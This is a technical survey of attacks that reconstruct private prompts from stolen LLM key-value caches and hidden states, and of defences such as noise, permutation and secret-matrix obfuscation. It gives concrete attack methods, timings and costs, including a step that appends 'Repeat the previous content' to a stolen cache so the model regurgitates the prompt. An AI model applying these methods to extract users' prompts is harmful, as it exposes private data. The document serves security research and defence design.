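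Most of Thomas and colleagues' few failures involved newlines, hyphens or accidentally repeated words, as in "the price price was high". In these cases, a likely but wrong token met the limit before the search reached the right one. They note that searching the full vocabulary would avoid these mistakes but would require more computation. This supports the view that early stopping is also the main weakness of the basic collision attack.

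### How long the attacks take

On Llama-3.2-1B, the basic collision attack took an average of 5.06 seconds to reconstruct a prompt from one layer. Searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary, about 16,000 tokens, cut this to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the average score. This shortcut cannot find a token outside that eighth, so it would score below its average on random strings.

Batch size also affects speed. Recovering a prompt took 12.94 seconds with 64 candidates at a time and 4.04 seconds with 512, though accuracy in the first and middle layers was slightly lower with 512 than with 256. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same limit for every batch size.

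These times are for the smallest model in the study, and Luo and colleagues do not name the GPU they used. Larger models need more computation per candidate, and longer prompts have more positions to recover. Thomas and colleagues needed about two minutes for 50 tokens, testing around 100 candidates per token. At that rate, a 10,000-token prompt would take nearly seven hours, and probably longer because the model has to attend to more text for each candidate as the search goes on. This is slow but feasible for a valuable prompt, and an attacker with several GPUs could work on many prompts at once.

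An attacker with the full cache of one of these five models can use the first-layer lookup, which is much faster. The attacker can look up all 10,000 tokens at once, without sorting candidates or waiting for earlier tokens. Comparing 10,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers with 128,256 table entries takes about 1.3 trillion multiplications, which should take a data-center GPU about a second or less. A mistake at one position would also not affect the next. The collision attack is therefore more important for an attacker who has only deeper layers.

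### Telling the model to repeat the prompt

A stolen cache lacks a new query, so the injection attack supplies one. The attacker loads the cache and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The model computes queries for the instruction's tokens, these queries attend to the stolen keys, and the stolen values then influence what the model generates. Each layer attends to its own part of the cache, so the attacker needs the parts for every layer.

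The reconstructions had an average BERTScore of 0.58 and an average ROUGE-L of 0.42. Those from LLaMA-7B scored highest, at 0.765 and 0.687, and those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowest, at 0.422 and 0.286. At these scores, the attacker often learns what the prompt was about but can't rely on the exact wording of the reconstruction.

Luo and colleagues think LLaMA-7B did best because multi-head attention preserves more of the context. The evidence for this is weak, since LLaMA-7B was the only multi-head model they tested and its training also differed from the others'. Collision+ recovered nearly everything from the grouped-query models, so their caches clearly contained the text, but the models didn't repeat it reliably.

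The instruction "Repeat the previous content." worked best on average, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a higher ROUGE-L with "Repeat what I said." (0.358 instead of 0.324). With "Summarize what I said.", the same model scored only 0.124. A low ROUGE-L for a summary doesn't necessarily mean the attack failed, because an accurate summary can use different words.

A real attacker could also reload the same cache and ask unlimited questions, such as who the money was for or how much it was. Luo and colleagues tested four general instructions, so their scores may underestimate what such an attacker could learn. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with restored conversations, Gemma and Qwen repeated a secret identifier in every attempt.

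*KV-Repurpose* (2026), which presents a testbed for reusing caches, reports a related leak. A passage was processed after a text that contained a family name, but only the passage's cache entries were kept. When a model later used these entries to answer questions about the passage, it gave the correct name at least once in three trials for 35 of 100 names. No names leaked when the earlier text contained no name. This was a side observation during development, but it suggests that a model can sometimes reveal text whose own cache entries the attacker doesn't have.

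Luo and colleagues put the injection attack's running time at a single inference step, but the model generates its reply one token at a time, so repeating a long prompt takes as long as writing an answer of the same length. This is still much faster than testing candidates at every position. However, a fluent reply may contain invented details, and an attacker can't tell which ones from the reply alone. An attacker with the weights could check by running the reply through the model and comparing the new cache with the stolen one. They could then use the collision attack only from the point where the two differ. Luo and colleagues did not test this combination.

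### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these three attacks on unprotected caches from larger models. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how cloud services run language models, describes all three but relies on Luo and colleagues' own results.

Yi and colleagues ran the closest test of larger models, using 3,000 user prompts from the WildChat collection. Their models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but they ran only the first layer of the largest, Qwen3-32B, so that it would fit on one GPU. After removing the obfuscation from the caches, they identified every token by comparing first-layer values with a precomputed table. The obfuscation had scrambled the order of the tokens within each block, whereas an unprotected cache would preserve that order. The results are therefore good evidence that first-layer lookup also works on larger models, but they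 don't cover deeper layers.

Size alone seems unlikely to protect a model. Larger models usually store at least as many numbers per token as smaller ones, while the number of possible tokens doesn't grow in proportion. A larger model should mainly increase the computation needed to test each candidate in the collision attack.

Changes in model design, such as latent attention, may matter more. Luo and colleagues point out that latent attention rules out direct inversion, but they tested no model that uses it. The collision attack should still work in principle, because an attacker with the weights can compute the compressed vector for each candidate token just as the service does.

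Some newer models keep a recurrent state in some of their layers instead of separate entries for each token. This state is a fixed-size set of numbers that every new token updates. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as examples. An attacker who has only the final state can't compare candidates position by position, because the state mixes contributions from many tokens.

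The attention layers in these models still have an ordinary KV cache, so the collision attack may work on them. First-layer lookup may fail if a recurrent layer comes before the first attention layer, because even that attention layer's keys and values then depend on the preceding text, and the attacker has to recover the tokens in order.

The recurrent state can leak information too. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers on conversations with known contents, then tested them on a small, noisy part of the state from other conversations. They could infer private facts, hidden response rules and personal attributes such as age. The classifiers only had to choose among known categories, which is much easier than reconstructing a prompt word for word.

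## Laboratory attacks with part of the cache or the wrong model

Collision+ recovered almost every prompt when the attacker had the exact weights of the model that produced the cache. Many people who might obtain a cache would have less to work with, perhaps only the public model that a company fine-tuned in private, or a disk that holds only some of the cache's layers.

### A related model and an unrelated one

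Luo and colleagues used the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to attack caches from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. They also used the weights of LLaMA-7B to attack caches from LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives BERTScores. Random text scores below about 0.1.

| Stolen cache | Attacker's weights | Attack | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
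| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Collision+ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Distilled Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Collision | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.635 |
| Distilled Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Collision+ | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | Collision+ | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The important difference between the two models in the LLaMA-2 case is that Meta trained each from scratch. Separately trained models represent the same token with unrelated numbers, while fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them only a little. Luo and colleagues call the case a mismatch of architecture, but both models have 32 layers, multi-head attention and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

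In the toy model from earlier, W_V = (1, 2) and the attacker's table lists 5 for "cat", 11 for "dog" and 10 for "sun". If fine-tuning changes W_V to (1.1, 2), the service stores 5.5, 11.3 and 10, and the nearest entry in the attacker's table is still the right token for all three. An unrelated model with W_V = (2, −1) would store 10, 2 and −5, and the attacker would get all three wrong.

The difference between two related models therefore acts like an error in the stolen vector. The attack still works if this error is small compared with the gaps between candidate tokens, as it usually is in the first layer. By the middle layer, the error has built up over 16 layers of slightly different weights. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the gaps widen again towards the last layer. The same may happen here, which could explain why the scores recover towards the last layer.

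Luo and colleagues offer another explanation for the middle layer. They tried several assumed ranks for Collision+'s threshold, and the best one improved on the basic attack by about 39% in both the first and last layers. None helped in the middle layer, so they infer that the correct token's rank there was above 128. But that rank comes from the local model's predictions, which depend on the text recovered so far, not on the layer under attack, so a poor rank is more likely to be a result of earlier mistakes than their cause.

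They conclude that the attack remains highly effective against fine-tuned models. That conclusion is fair for the first layer, but in the middle layer Collision+ had a ROUGE-L of 0.122, so it recovered very little of the wording. In the last layer, the estimated success rate for one token of rank 64 in the excerpt from "The Bitter Lesson" was 97.82%. At that rate, the chance of recovering 20 such tokens without a mistake is about 64%, and the chance of recovering 100 is about 11%.

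Collision+ also needs more access when the attacker lacks the right weights. Without the distilled model, an attacker can't generate its caches themselves, so they would have to submit known text to the service and read the resulting cache. Someone with only a stolen disk would probably have to use the basic attack. A first-layer lookup with the base model's table might do better than either attack, because it compares each vector with the whole vocabulary and a mistake at one position doesn't affect the next. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

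The injection attack's BERTScore was 0.610 on the distilled model's caches, nearly the same as the 0.616 on those of Llama-3.1-8B itself. With the unrelated LLaMA weights, the score fell to 0.087.

### When the weights are secret

These results suggest that keeping the weights secret can protect a cache from outsiders, provided the model isn't closely related to a public one. Secrecy doesn't protect the cache from the operator, who needs the weights to run the service. An exception is when a developer rents hardware from a cloud company and keeps the weights inside a trusted execution environment, because the cloud company might then be able to read an offloaded cache without having the model.

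An outsider may not know whether a secret model is related to a public one. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong and colleagues check this using hidden states. Their attacker sends a set of prompts through a public model and trains a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress and restore the resulting states. The attacker must then run the same prompts through the secret model, read its states and measure how well the autoencoder restores them. It restores states from the public model's descendants well and other states badly. In tests on 13 independent models and about 200 fine-tuned, merged or adapted versions of Llama 3, the method separated the two groups almost perfectly.

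Knowing the base model helped Dong and colleagues less than one might expect. Their main attack starts with arbitrary input vectors, runs them through the model, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the resulting states match the stolen ones. It then picks the token whose embedding is nearest to each vector. They scored the attack with token F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong tokens and has a maximum of 100. The attack scored 91 on long prompts about mental health when it used the middle layer and the right weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

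They then used that model to attack two related models. The score was 43 for a medical fine-tune and 31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even after they had trained the attacker's model to imitate each target's states. On coding prompts, the score fell from 76 to 30 for the fine-tune and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results agree with Luo and colleagues' weak results in the middle layer, although the method and the stolen data were different.

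### Inverters trained on the attacker's own prompts

An attacker who can submit prompts and read the resulting states can also work without a copy of the model. Each prompt gives a pair of known text and matching states, and with enough pairs the attacker can train a separate model, called an inverter, to turn states back into text.

Dong and colleagues trained T5, a small translation model, to reconstruct prompts from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On prompts of about 26 tokens that resembled the training data, it had a token F1 of 97 and reproduced 61% of the prompts exactly. On a different collection with about 177 tokens per prompt, the F1 fell to 73 and it reproduced no prompts exactly. It often left out whole sentences from long prompts, and it produced nothing meaningful for long coding prompts, which were unlike its training data. It also worked on a related model, Llama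 3, without retraining, with a best F1 of 79.

With the right weights, by contrast, the gradient attack needs no training prompts, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what kind of text to expect. The kind of text still affects accuracy, as the lower score on coding prompts shows. The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from Llama 3's middle layer with an F1 of 86.88, and many of its mistakes were near misses, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The share of short Llama-2-7B prompts it reproduced exactly fell with depth, from 53% at layer 2 to 27% at layer 24 and 4% at the last layer.

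In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), Luo, Yu and Xiao found that an inverter can be much simpler. (This is not the Luo who led the work on KV caches.) They studied systems in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a model and pass on the hidden states. The attacker runs some of the later layers, doesn't know the weights of the earlier ones, and can submit prompts like any other user.

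After the first layer, the hidden states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and for the same sentence about a cat differed greatly at the position of the animal and only slightly at the words after it. A hidden state thus mostly reflects its own token, and the text before it has a smaller effect. The attacker can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict each token from its state alone. Such a classifier works on prompts of any length, and a mistake on one token doesn't cause mistakes on others.

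The table shows how the share of tokens recovered from Llama-3.2-1B fell as queries and training data were removed. The test texts differ between rows, so small differences mean little.

| Attacker's own queries | Attacker's text | Early layer | Middle layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Same kind as the victim's | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Unlimited | Wikipedia, while the victim's prompts contain personal data | 92% | 89% | 81% |
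| 16 examples of each token | Random tokens | 95% | 70% | 33% |
| One example of each token | Random tokens | 87% | 51% | 13% |

Training a classifier on the wrong kind of text causes errors mainly because that text lacks some of the victim's tokens. A classifier for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text but 61% in a set of questions, where it had never seen about a quarter of the tokens. Luo, Yu and Xiao solved this by placing each missing token after 256 different stretches of random text. For Phi-3.5, which has a small vocabulary, this took 73 million tokens of queries. They priced these at about $183 at GPT-4o's rates, whereas one example of each token would have cost 8 cents.

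### From hidden states to cached keys and values

Both of these papers attacked hidden states, whereas a cache contains keys and values. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* recomputed keys and values from the hidden states entering each layer. In every model with full attention, the results matched the cached ones bit for bit. A layer's cache entry therefore can't contain any information about the prompt that the hidden state lacks, but it may contain less.

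It is uncertain how much accuracy an inverter would lose in practice. Collision+ shows that the keys and values still distinguish the tokens, at least for an attacker who has the right weights. The closest test of a trained inverter on cached vectors is the linear decoder in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, which typically identified 50% to 80% of tokens. A more flexible classifier would probably do better, and an attacker could combine its predictions from several layers.

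An attacker who can submit prompts may be able to recover text from first-layer values without the weights or an inverter. A first-layer value depends only on the token, so an attacker who sees the cached value of each token once has the complete codebook. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would fit in a single prompt of the maximum length. The attacker would still need the tokenizer to know which token was at each position. None of these papers tried this, but it follows from the formula for first-layer values. A storage administrator who is also a customer of the service could both submit prompts and read the cache, so keeping the weights secret would not protect the first layer from them.

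### Missing layers, heads and tokens

The collision attack needs only one layer of the cache if the attacker has the right model weights. The injection attack needs every layer, because a layer whose cache entries are missing passes the wrong input to the next. Luo and colleagues write that the injection attack fails when only fragments of the cache are available, but they give no scores for incomplete caches.

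Part of a layer's cache can be enough to recover the prompt. Large deployments split the heads across GPUs, but Yi and colleagues point out that an attacker can match a single first-layer value head against a dictionary of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head holds 128 16-bit numbers per token, or 2,048 bits, while identifying a token takes only 17 bits.

Suppose an attacker finds the third block of a prompt but not the first two. First-layer lookup still works on that block's 16 tokens. The collision attack on a deeper layer can't start, because that layer's entries also depend on the 32 missing tokens, which the attacker doesn't know. The attack becomes possible again if the missing blocks contain public text, such as a standard system prompt.

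If the attacker has many loose blocks, the first-layer keys should also help put them in order. After identifying a token from the values, the attacker can compute its unrotated key and find the RoPE rotation that turns it into the stolen key, which gives the token's position.

The injection attack may work well even when tokens are missing, as long as the attacker has every layer for the tokens that remain. The best evidence is indirect and comes from a test of cache reuse. *KV-Repurpose* stores a document's cache and reuses it after a different opening text, correcting only the rotation of the keys. On questions about single research papers, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 with the reused cache, the same as with a freshly computed one, and 0.04 without the document. An attacker who stole only the document's section of a cache could presumably load it and ask about its contents too. Questions that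 required combining several documents were harder, and in one test the score fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

### Eviction, quantization and latent attention

Some services shrink the cache in ways that also remove information. Eviction here means permanently dropping the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. One method, H2O, keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention. Eviction can remove most of the cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* compared H2O and four other methods with between 32 and 384 of 512 tokens kept.

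Luo and colleagues state that their injection attack still works after H2O evicts part of the cache, but they report no test. The claim is plausible because an eviction method is only useful if the model can still answer from the remaining entries, and the injection attack relies on the same ability. The attacker should get the gist of the prompt, but a password might be lost if its tokens received little attention.

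The collision attack would have to guess the missing tokens too. If one token is missing, the next surviving entry depends on two unknown tokens, so the attacker has to test pairs. Taking the 256 most likely candidates for each gives 65,536 pairs, which is feasible. A gap of ten tokens would be infeasible unless the text was very predictable. Some methods drop different tokens in different layers, and an attacker with the whole cache could then fill many of the gaps.

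Rounding the stored numbers should do less damage to the attack. An attacker who knows the format can round the candidates' entries in the same way before comparing them. At 4 bits per number, a key in Llama-3.1-8B still has 4,096 bits, though some candidates will become hard to tell apart. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) asserts that attacks on the cache remain effective when it is compressed or quantized, citing Luo and colleagues among others. But Luo and colleagues didn't test quantized caches, so their results can't settle whether the attacks still work on them.

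| Change to the cache | Direct inversion of the first layer | Collision attack | Injection attack | Nearest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Should recover the remaining tokens where it worked before | Has to guess across gaps | Should recover the gist | None on a stolen cache |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Small errors | Little effect | Little effect | von Strauss found no collisions between hidden states |
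| Rounding to 4 bits | More errors | Some candidates look alike | Depends on how well the model still answers | von Strauss found 1,713 colliding pairs in one model |
| Latent attention | No unique inverse | Should work | Should work | A linear decoder read every first-layer test token of Kimi-VL |

Most of these entries are predictions. Luo and colleagues tested none of the three changes, and the tests in the last column used different methods or data. Dong and colleagues included quantization among four defences for hidden states and concluded that none fully prevented inversion.

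### A name that appeared only in earlier text

Someone who steals part of a cache may also learn something about text outside that part. In the *KV-Repurpose* test, 35 of 100 names leaked from the text before the saved passage. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi of the memory company Kioxia ran the test on GPT-OSS-120B with common American and Japanese surnames. They loaded the passage's cache without the earlier text, asked a question about the passage, and told the model to say the user's name.

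The name reached the passage's entries through attention. Each position in the passage could attend to the name, and the result went into the hidden state from which the next layer computed its keys and values. The first layer can't have contributed, because each of its entries depends only on its own token. The same mixing across positions also makes deeper layers harder to invert.

The experiment's design favored recovery in one way and possibly in another. A name counted as recovered if it appeared in at least one of three attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt was somewhere between 12% and 35%. The original prompt also told the model to recall the name. As printed, that instruction comes after the passage but inside the same marked section. If the saved cache included the instruction's entries, they would be an obvious source of the name. If it didn't, the instruction can't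 have affected the result, because later text never affects earlier entries. The paper describes the saved cache as containing only the passage.

Nothing leaked in the control, where no name came before the passage, so lucky guessing probably does not explain the 35. The researchers tested only one model and did not try to recover anything longer or less common than a surname.

Ordinary prefix caching avoids the problem between users because it reuses a block only when all the text before it is identical, so the second user must already have supplied any name in that text. Systems that reuse documents after different openings lack this safeguard, and the safeguard doesn't stop an attacker who steals a later block. Deleting only the blocks that contain a name may also leave traces of it in the blocks that follow.

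*KV-Repurpose* therefore builds each document's cache in a separate request, with a fixed system prompt and no user text before the document. This takes an extra request the first time somebody uses a document, but it keeps information from users' text out of the cache.

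## Noise, permutation and secret matrices: how the protections work and what their authors measured

A service can keep a user's text out of a shared document's cache, but a prompt's own cache is computed from the prompt, so the service can only disguise the stored keys and values. The disguise has to stop an attacker from telling which token produced an entry, while still letting the model compute with the entry or quickly restore it. Researchers have tried random noise, shuffling and secret matrices.

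### Noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for measuring how much random noise hides. A randomized procedure F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighboring inputs D and D′ and any set O of possible outputs,

P(F(D) in O) ≤ e^ε × P(F(D′) in O) + δ

For a cache, D and D′ would be the caches of two different prompts, and the output would be the noisy copy that the service stores. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much more likely one prompt is than the other to produce a given noisy copy. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the limit is about 2.7 times, so an attacker learns little from the copy. With ε = 10^8, the limit is a number with more than 43 million digits, which is no meaningful guarantee.

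Noise can hide the difference between two caches only if that difference has a limit. Luo and colleagues therefore clipped each tensor before adding noise. If its Frobenius norm was above a threshold C, they scaled the tensor down:

K_noisy = K × min(1, C / ‖K‖) + Gaussian noise

Clipping limits each tensor's norm to C, so two clipped tensors can be at most 2C apart. A larger C or a smaller ε requires more noise. The researchers set C to the median norm of the caches produced by 1,000 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They added noise to keys and values separately and set δ to 10^-5.

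At the conventional privacy budgets of ε = 1 and ε = 10, and even at ε = 10^7, Llama-3.2-1B scored about 0.05 on MMLU and zero on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Guessing would score 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model was presumably no longer giving answers in a valid form. Luo and colleagues used ε = 10^8 for their main comparison, where the model still worked to some extent.

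| Model | MMLU without noise | MMLU with noise | SQuAD without noise | SQuAD with noise | Collision+ BERTScore with noise (first, middle, last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 0.109, 0.937, 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.335 | 0.262 | 0.457 | 0.258 | 0.973, 0.995, 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.379 | 0.652 | 0.012 | 0.967, 0.938, 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.668 | 0.283 | 0.708 | 0.026 | 0.639, 0.986, 0.999 |
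| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.620 | 0.042 | 0.630 | 0.000 | 0.331, 0.432, 0.373 |

With the noise added, Llama-3.1-8B did hardly better than guessing on MMLU, yet an attacker with the last layer of its cache could still reconstruct prompts almost perfectly. The noise protected Qwen2.5-Math-7B better, but that model could no longer answer questions either. The noise was more effective against the injection attack, whose BERTScore on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.616 to 0.115. That attack works only if the model can still use the cache, so it fails when noise ruins the model's answers.

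Changing the amount of noise didn't both protect the prompts and keep the model usable. At ε = 10^7, the model had stopped working, but the basic collision attack on Llama-3.2-1B still had BERTScores between 0.469 and 0.672. With less noise, at ε = 10^9, both the model and the attacks performed almost as well as normal. Clipping seems to have caused little of the model's loss of accuracy. When Luo and colleagues raised the clipping threshold C to clip fewer caches, the SQuAD score at ε = 10^8 fell further, because a larger C also means more noise.

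### Why attention tolerates so little noise

Luo and colleagues point out that most numbers in a cache are close to zero, so noise of the same size everywhere overwhelms them. The attention step can then magnify the errors, because a token's weight depends on the exponential of its score. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token gets e^8 / (e^8 + 1,000), or about 75% of the attention. If noise in the keys then shifts each irrelevant score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the scores that rise gain much more weight than the scores that fall lose. The average exponential therefore goes from 1 to about 7.4, and the relevant token's share drops to about 29%.

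Noise makes the attacker's task less difficult than the model's. The attacker needs only one layer, and random errors rarely make a wrong token the closest match, while the model has to work with noisy keys and values in every layer.

Adding equal noise in every direction may be wasteful because a model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 shapes of Gaussian noise on single hidden states. None gave both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy against an attacker who adapted to the noise.

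With one shape of noise on Mistral-7B, an attacker who simply picked the nearest of 500 candidate prompts was right 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that disturbed the model equally. But an attacker who knew the shape and gave less weight to the noisiest directions was right every time. With another shape, even the best attacker was right at most 0.1% of the time in all 32 combinations of model and layer that Bell tried, but the noise made the model less useful.

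Bell also proved a lower bound. Let d be the width of the hidden state and 𝒦 the allowed change in the model's predictions, and consider differences between states that affect the predictions by no more than a fixed amount ρ. For any full-rank Gaussian noise, at least one such difference Δ satisfies

Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ ≥ ρ²d / (2𝒦)

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The left side is the squared size of the difference relative to the noise, so the most exposed direction becomes easier to detect as models get wider. Bell notes that this direction may not separate any two real prompts, which makes the 1,536 tests better evidence about practical attacks than the theorem.

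Bell studied one hidden state per prompt and left full caches for later work. Noise would probably protect a full cache even less, because an attacker could combine its many noisy vectors.

### KV-Shield's fixed shuffle

Shuffling the numbers in a vector keeps their exact values, so it needn't reduce accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in KV-Shield, a design for phones published in September 2024 in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*. The attacker they assume resembles Trail of Bits' listener and can read a GPU's local memory but not its main memory. They considered keeping the whole cache in a TEE, but the small devices they list have only 15 to 32 MB of protected memory.

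KV-Shield keeps a secret permutation matrix Π in the TEE and works as follows:

1. When the model starts, the TEE reorders the columns of the query, key and value weights, replacing each W with WΠ.
2. The GPU multiplies the layer's input by these weights and gets qΠ, kΠ and vΠ. It stores only the shuffled keys and values.
3. The GPU computes attention. The scores stay the same because qΠ(kΠ)ᵀ = qΠΠᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ. The output is a shuffled vector, aΠ.
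4. The TEE multiplies this by Πᵀ to restore the original order.

For example, Π might turn the query (1, 2, 3) into (3, 1, 2) and the key (4, 5, 6) into (6, 4, 5). The dot product of the query and key is 32 both before and after the permutation.

Yang and colleagues derived these equations but didn't attack a shuffled cache. Their security analysis is one short paragraph asserting that an attacker could not recreate the conversation.

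Yang and colleagues measured the delay in an emulated TEE with 16 MB of memory. For a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, shuffling the weights took 84 seconds per layer, and restoring one attention output took 4.3 seconds per layer. They estimate that preparing a model of more than 20 layers could take 5 minutes. That matches the 16 seconds per layer in their smallest test, but at 84 seconds per layer, 20 layers would take 28 minutes. During use, restoring the attention outputs of a 32-layer model would take over two minutes per token. They call the delay unacceptable and explain that they used simple loops. Reordering 4,096 numbers is trivial for a processor, so a better program would surely be much faster.

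The security problems are harder to fix. Luo and colleagues object that shuffling preserves the statistics of the values. The vector (3, 1, 2) has the same mean, spread and largest number as (1, 2, 3), so an attacker can still compare these statistics with those of candidates.

KV-Shield uses the same shuffle until the model restarts. An attacker who can submit a known token and read its shuffled first-layer value could compare it with the unshuffled value and see where each number went. A few more tokens would resolve any ties between equal numbers.

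Luo and colleagues' third objection is that KV-Shield conflicts with RoPE. If the weights shuffle the coordinates first, RoPE rotates the wrong pairs together and the attention scores change. A developer could rearrange RoPE's pairs and angles to match, but the GPU would then need the new arrangement, which would reveal part of the secret. KV-Shield's equations also treat a layer as a single attention head. With several heads, the shuffle can't mix coordinates from different heads without changing the scores.

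Belikov and Fedotov describe a more direct attack on open models, in which someone who knows the public weights W and can see WΠ on the GPU solves for Π by matching columns. The attack may not need the access to main memory that Yang and colleagues rule out. Trail of Bits' listener collected about 80 MB of weights from local memory in one pass through a model, and even a fragment of a shuffled column could be enough to find the matching column in the public weights.

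### Recognizing a vector without undoing the shuffle

Luo and colleagues didn't run their attacks on KV-Shield, but other experiments provide strong evidence that shuffling alone fails to hide text. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, ICML 2025) reports a token-matching attack that remains effective against several permutation and noise defenses. The attack targets schemes in which several parties run a model together and at least one of them sees shuffled hidden states.

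One such scheme is PermLLM. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), who proposed it, acknowledged that a shuffle can't give perfect secrecy but considered it secure in practice because of the "almost infinite number of possible permutations". For 4,096 numbers, that count has about 13,000 digits.

But an attacker doesn't have to find the right permutation, because all permutations of a vector become identical when sorted. Thomas and colleagues sort the numbers in the stolen vector and in each candidate's vector, then add up the absolute differences between the two. Suppose the stolen vector is (7, 1, 3), and the candidates are "cat" at (3, 7, 1) and "dog" at (3, 6, 2). The stolen vector and "cat" both sort to (1, 3, 7), while "dog" sorts to (2, 3, 6). The total difference is 0 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so the token is "cat".

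A scheme can also shuffle the order of the tokens. The attack then relies on causal order and starts with the first token, the only one whose hidden state doesn't depend on any other token. The attacker computes the hidden state of each candidate for the first position, compares it with all the stolen vectors, and sets the matching vector aside. The attacker then repeats the search for the second position with the remaining vectors.

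Thomas and colleagues repeated the test they had run on unshuffled hidden states, this time with both kinds of shuffling and a different permutation of the numbers in each vector. They recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of the prompts exactly from Gemma-2-2B-IT, depending on the layer, and between 97.6% and 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack succeeded even though these shuffles were fresh, whereas KV-Shield reuses the same one.

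How much this matters for a scheme depends on who receives the shuffled vectors. PermLLM sends them to the user, who already knows the prompt. Another scheme, STIP, sends them to the server, even though the shuffle is supposed to hide the prompt from the server. STIP also withholds the table of token embeddings from the server, but Thomas and colleagues point out that many models use the same table in their output layer, which the server has.

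STIP's developers and those of Centaur, a related scheme, also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of dependence. The theorem implies that a randomly transformed and shuffled vector is, on average, less correlated with the original than a projection of the original onto a single number. Thomas and colleagues reply that a low correlation doesn't prevent reconstruction, and that even a single number may identify an input. In the earlier toy model, one number was enough to distinguish "cat", "dog" and "sun".

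They also combined shuffling with other changes to Gemma-2-2B-IT. The table shows the highest ROUGE-L from any tested layer and the model's LiveBench score relative to the unchanged model. LiveBench is a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

| Change to the model | No shuffle | Token order shuffled | Numbers shuffled | Both shuffled | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
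| Noise of 0.01 in the embeddings | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 in the embeddings | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| One random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise of 0.01 did little by itself, but combined with a shuffle it almost completely stopped the attack without degrading the model's performance. This is the most encouraging result for a low-overhead defense in these tests. Thomas and colleagues caution that a better version of the attack might still succeed. For instance, an attacker who kept several candidates at each position might do much better. They didn't test first-layer keys and values, which an attacker can identify without knowing the other tokens.

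### From SKM to KV-Cloak

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to avoid both the accuracy loss from noise and the weaknesses of a fixed shuffle. It processes one cache block of one attention head at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys in such a block form a matrix K with b = 16 rows, one per token, and d = 128 columns. KV-Cloak treats values the same way.

Luo and colleagues start with a simpler scheme that multiplies K by a secret invertible matrix on each side:

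K′ = SKM

S mixes the tokens with one another, and M mixes the numbers within each key. The service recovers K by computing S⁻¹K′M⁻¹. An attacker who sees only K′ can't compare a row with candidate tokens, because each row is a blend of 16 keys.

This scheme fails if the attacker can submit prompts and read the protected blocks. Subtracting two blocks gives

K′₁ − K′₂ = S(K₁ − K₂)M

The attacker can isolate the columns of S and the rows of M by choosing prompts with suitable differences. In the toy model with W_V = (1, 2), the values of "cat", "sun" and "dog" are 5, 10 and 11. If a block holds two tokens, S has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 5), and M is left out, the service stores "cat sun" as (25, 65) and "cat dog" as (27, 70). The difference is (2, 5), which is the second column of S. For a real block, Luo and colleagues estimate that the work takes on the order of b²d + bd² operations. That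 is about 300,000, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

They therefore added a random permutation matrix P, which the service draws anew for each block:

K′ = SPKM

If the shuffle swaps "cat" and "dog" in the second example, the service stores (21, 58) instead of (27, 70). The difference from the first block is now (−4, −7), which isn't a multiple of either column of S. The attacker can no longer just subtract blocks, because each has its own unknown order.

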